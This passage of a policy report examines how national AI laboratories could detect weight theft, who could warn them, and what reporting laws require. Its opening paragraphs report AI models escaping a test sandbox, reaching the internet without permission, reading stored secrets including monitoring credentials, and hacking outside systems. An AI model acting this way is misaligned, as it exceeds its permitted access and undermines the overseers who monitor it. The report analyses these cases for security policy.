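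The June alert resembles the hostile server that ANU's staff closed in December 2018. In both cases, someone saw a real sign of trouble, treated it as minor and did not find out how far it went. 27 June was a Saturday, so OpenAI did have people reading alerts at the weekend. A month earlier, another team had also seen models reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

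During the incident, the models also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, so a laboratory has good reason to have someone else monitor its systems too.

Outsiders wanted much more information than OpenAI's first announcement gave. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called on the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The technical report came out five weeks after the announcement and is candid about the missed alerts, although by then the company faced questions from state prosecutors as well as experts.

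In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed such escapes. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned against assuming that the others had had none, and Meta soon reported that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Of the seven cases at AI developers, only Hugging Face's became public because the victim chose to announce it. Like the institutes' record, this list omits cases that were handled quietly and successfully. Still, OpenAI's silence in 2023 and Meta's late report are evidence that AI companies, like institutes, do not disclose everything they know.

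### National laboratories with and without secret weights

Some national AI programmes publish their models' weights, so a thief has nothing to gain by stealing them. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the weights of their Apertus models in September 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, has released the weights of its Falcon models. Intruders could still steal unfinished versions, training data or users' questions from such programmes.

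In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its unpublished reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. A public laboratory can therefore hold valuable secret model weights without having trained the model, and a theft would harm the company that owns them as well as the state.

### How far the comparison with research institutes holds

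Research institutes often share networks and computers with outsiders. Apertus was developed in this kind of environment, as the Swiss centre's machines serve scientists from many fields. A laboratory with secret weights can keep them on a closed system, and weapons laboratories have long kept secrets this way. KINAC and JAXA are therefore more comparable to a university consortium than to Los Alamos.

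People with legitimate access were involved much more often in the AI companies' cases than in the institutes'. Ding was an employee, Mistral's 2024 leak came from a customer, the chat group reached Mythos through a contractor, and the person who leaked LLaMA had presumably received it as an approved researcher. Among the seventeen intrusions at institutes, only the Tianjin leak has led anyone to suspect an insider. Part of this difference comes from how the cases were chosen, because a list of intrusions would not include an employee who copies files. But a national laboratory with visiting researchers, contractors and industrial partners has to consider both intruders and insiders.

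Ding sent Google's files from Google's network to an account on Google's cloud service. A network operator would have seen a Google employee using a Google service, so the kind of outside monitoring that KISTI's centre and Canada's signals agency provide is less effective in such a case. The laboratory or its cloud supplier is much better placed to catch someone like Ding.

Money helps more with investigating an intrusion than with detecting it. Google and OpenAI have far more money than any institute in the record, but they missed early signs too. Afterwards, Google had enough records to find the first year of uploads. OpenAI could put teams from across the company on the Hugging Face case, bring in the security firm CrowdStrike, and reconstruct the incident almost day by day. KINAC lacked proper forensic equipment, and a national AI laboratory that spends most of its budget on chips and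 electricity may be closer to KINAC's position.

A national AI laboratory would probably have closer ties to an intelligence service than the NRC had. The NRC had no CSE sensors before its breach, but a government that considers its model strategically important can install monitoring from the start and ask allied services to watch for attacks. Companies have also built such ties, and by 2024 OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board. These ties would make the laboratory more likely to receive a private warning, but the public might be less likely to hear of it, because the intelligence service would want to protect its sources.

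The hardest premise to judge is how valuable a target the laboratory is. Spies who badly want its model may attack that laboratory alone, so no other victim could warn it, though friendly intelligence services would have more reason to watch for them. Spies who want the most capable model may well try a leading company first. The laboratory's model is more attractive if its staff trained it on secret data, because models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

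These differences make it doubtful that the institutes' detection rates would apply to a national AI laboratory. Their experience of warnings is more useful, because a laboratory would still be warned only if whoever noticed something had a reason to tell it and a way to do so.

### Who could warn the laboratory

An investigator who finds stolen model weights on a hacker's server may not be able to tell whose they are, because weights have no equivalent of the letterhead that often identifies a document's owner. Accompanying files may name the model, but a careful thief could delete them. To recognise the model, an intelligence service would need something from the laboratory to compare it with, such as digital fingerprints of the files, the key to a watermark, or questions to which the model gives distinctive answers.

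The laboratory would have to hand over the means of identifying its model, such as a file fingerprint or a set of distinctive questions, before any theft. The fingerprint changes if the thief compresses the model, and the questions help only if the investigator can run the model or send it prompts. Sharing any of this material with a foreign partner also reveals that the model exists, which its owner may want to keep secret.

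Fortunately, an outsider can warn the laboratory without recognising the model.

- A network operator would need to see a large transfer, or a steady flow to an unfamiliar destination, and know which of the laboratory's machines should never send data there.
- A cloud supplier would need to see an unusual account or program reading the weights, and to have the customer's permission to monitor this.
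- Police or a foreign intelligence service would need access to a server the thieves use, and would have to recognise the laboratory's addresses in its records.
- Another AI company or a model-hosting service might find a copy online, or find the laboratory's credentials while investigating a breach of its own.

The Hugging Face case shows how easily such evidence can fail to reach the right person. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. When OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone there had understood its importance.

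A national AI laboratory could make itself easier to warn by registering its network addresses with the national cyber agency and giving the agency a telephone number that someone answers at weekends. This would cost very little compared with training a model. It would have shortened the delay at KAERI if KISTI's centre had been willing to call.

### Who must be told

If the laboratory does learn of a theft, several laws may require a report, but they define a reportable incident very differently.

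| Rule | Whom it covers | Does a theft of weights count by itself? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Not clearly | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Providers that sign it | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days for a first report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
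| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of very large models | Only if it leads to death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | The state's emergency services office |
| US Federal Information Security Modernization Act (2014) | Federal agencies, including systems that contractors run for them | Probably, if it qualifies as a major incident | Seven days for notifying Congress | Congressional committees |

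The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Secretly copying a model may cause none of these for years. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, fills much of this gap by explicitly listing the theft of model weights.

A national AI laboratory may fall outside both. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models that their makers develop and use solely for scientific research. It also presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

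6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A secret model of the same size would therefore fall below the threshold, although the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

California's law has an even larger gap. The wording quoted by the California State Assembly covers unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only when it "results in death or bodily injury". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need to hear of critical incidents so they can intervene before a catastrophe. That is a sound reason for the law to require a report as soon as weights are stolen, even if nobody has been hurt.

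SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident either, because, according to KQED, the law excludes the kind of safety test the company was running. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). In any case, California would probably struggle to enforce the law against a federal laboratory, even one in the state, such as Livermore.

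The US rule on reporting incidents at federal agencies, which is older than any of the AI laws, may fit a national AI laboratory best. An agency must notify Congress within seven days of having reasonable grounds to conclude that a major incident has occurred. Under government guidance, major incidents include those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or the economy, so the duty to report can apply before any harm occurs. Being run by a contractor does not exempt Los Alamos. However, the law treats national security systems separately, and the weights of a model for weapons research might well be stored on such a system.

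None of these rules would require the laboratory to tell the public about a theft of model weights. The privacy laws that forced ANU and Idaho to contact people would seldom apply to weights. The laboratory also could not report a theft it had not detected.

### National prestige and confidential reports

Governments often justify a national AI laboratory by arguing that the country should not depend on foreign companies. If a foreign intelligence service steals the laboratory's model, the government has paid for technology that a rival can use at almost no cost. The ministry that receives the laboratory's report may also have promoted and funded it, in which case the theft would embarrass both. A company at least answers to customers and investors who might punish it for hiding a breach.

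OpenAI's reasons for keeping quiet in 2023 would also apply to such a laboratory. It might have no customer data to protect, and its model would still work after the theft. Officials could also argue that other spies would learn from an announcement that the laboratory was vulnerable, as happened to ANU within an hour of its disclosure.

An employee who disagreed would risk a lot by talking to a reporter. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that late changes to SB 53 excluded most people who work for AI companies from its whistleblower protections. The law protects disclosures about only four types of incident, and three of those count only if someone has already died or been injured. At a state laboratory, an employee might also be prosecuted for revealing official secrets. Leaks helped expose the breaches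 at KAERI and RUAG, but a national AI laboratory might be better at preventing leaks.

Some incentives favour disclosure. If OpenAI's model weights were stolen from Los Alamos, OpenAI would presumably insist on being told, so the laboratory could not keep the theft entirely within the government. A government may also want to accuse a rival publicly, as Canada and China each did. And if a copy of the weights appears online, as happened with LLaMA, denial becomes pointless.

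Confidential reporting to a government body avoids much of the embarrassment that makes laboratories reluctant to report. It also keeps thieves from learning what investigators know, and lets the government warn other laboratories about them. Kevin Mandia of FireEye proposed a similar private exchange of warnings after the SolarWinds attack. The Ding case suggests that police can act quickly if they are told in time. The FBI carried out its first search eight days after Google discovered Ding's earlier uploads, and one day before he was due to fly to Beijing. OpenAI did not report its 2023 intrusion to the FBI, so nobody with access to intelligence about foreign hackers could test the company's belief that the intruder was acting alone.

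KAERI reported its breach promptly to the authorities but still denied it to a lawmaker, which shows the main weakness of confidential reporting. A confidential report helps only if its recipient has reasons to act on it. A national cyber agency is a better recipient than the ministry that funds the laboratory, although an intelligence service that runs the agency may have its own reasons for secrecy. A parliamentary committee with access to the report could press for disclosure once the investigation no longer needed protection, as the Swiss delegation did over RUAG.

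To preserve some public oversight, SB 53 requires California's emergency office to publish an annual summary of reported incidents from 2027, without identifying the companies. This can keep a company anonymous in California because the state has several large AI developers. In a country with only one national AI laboratory, such a summary would reveal which laboratory had lost its model.
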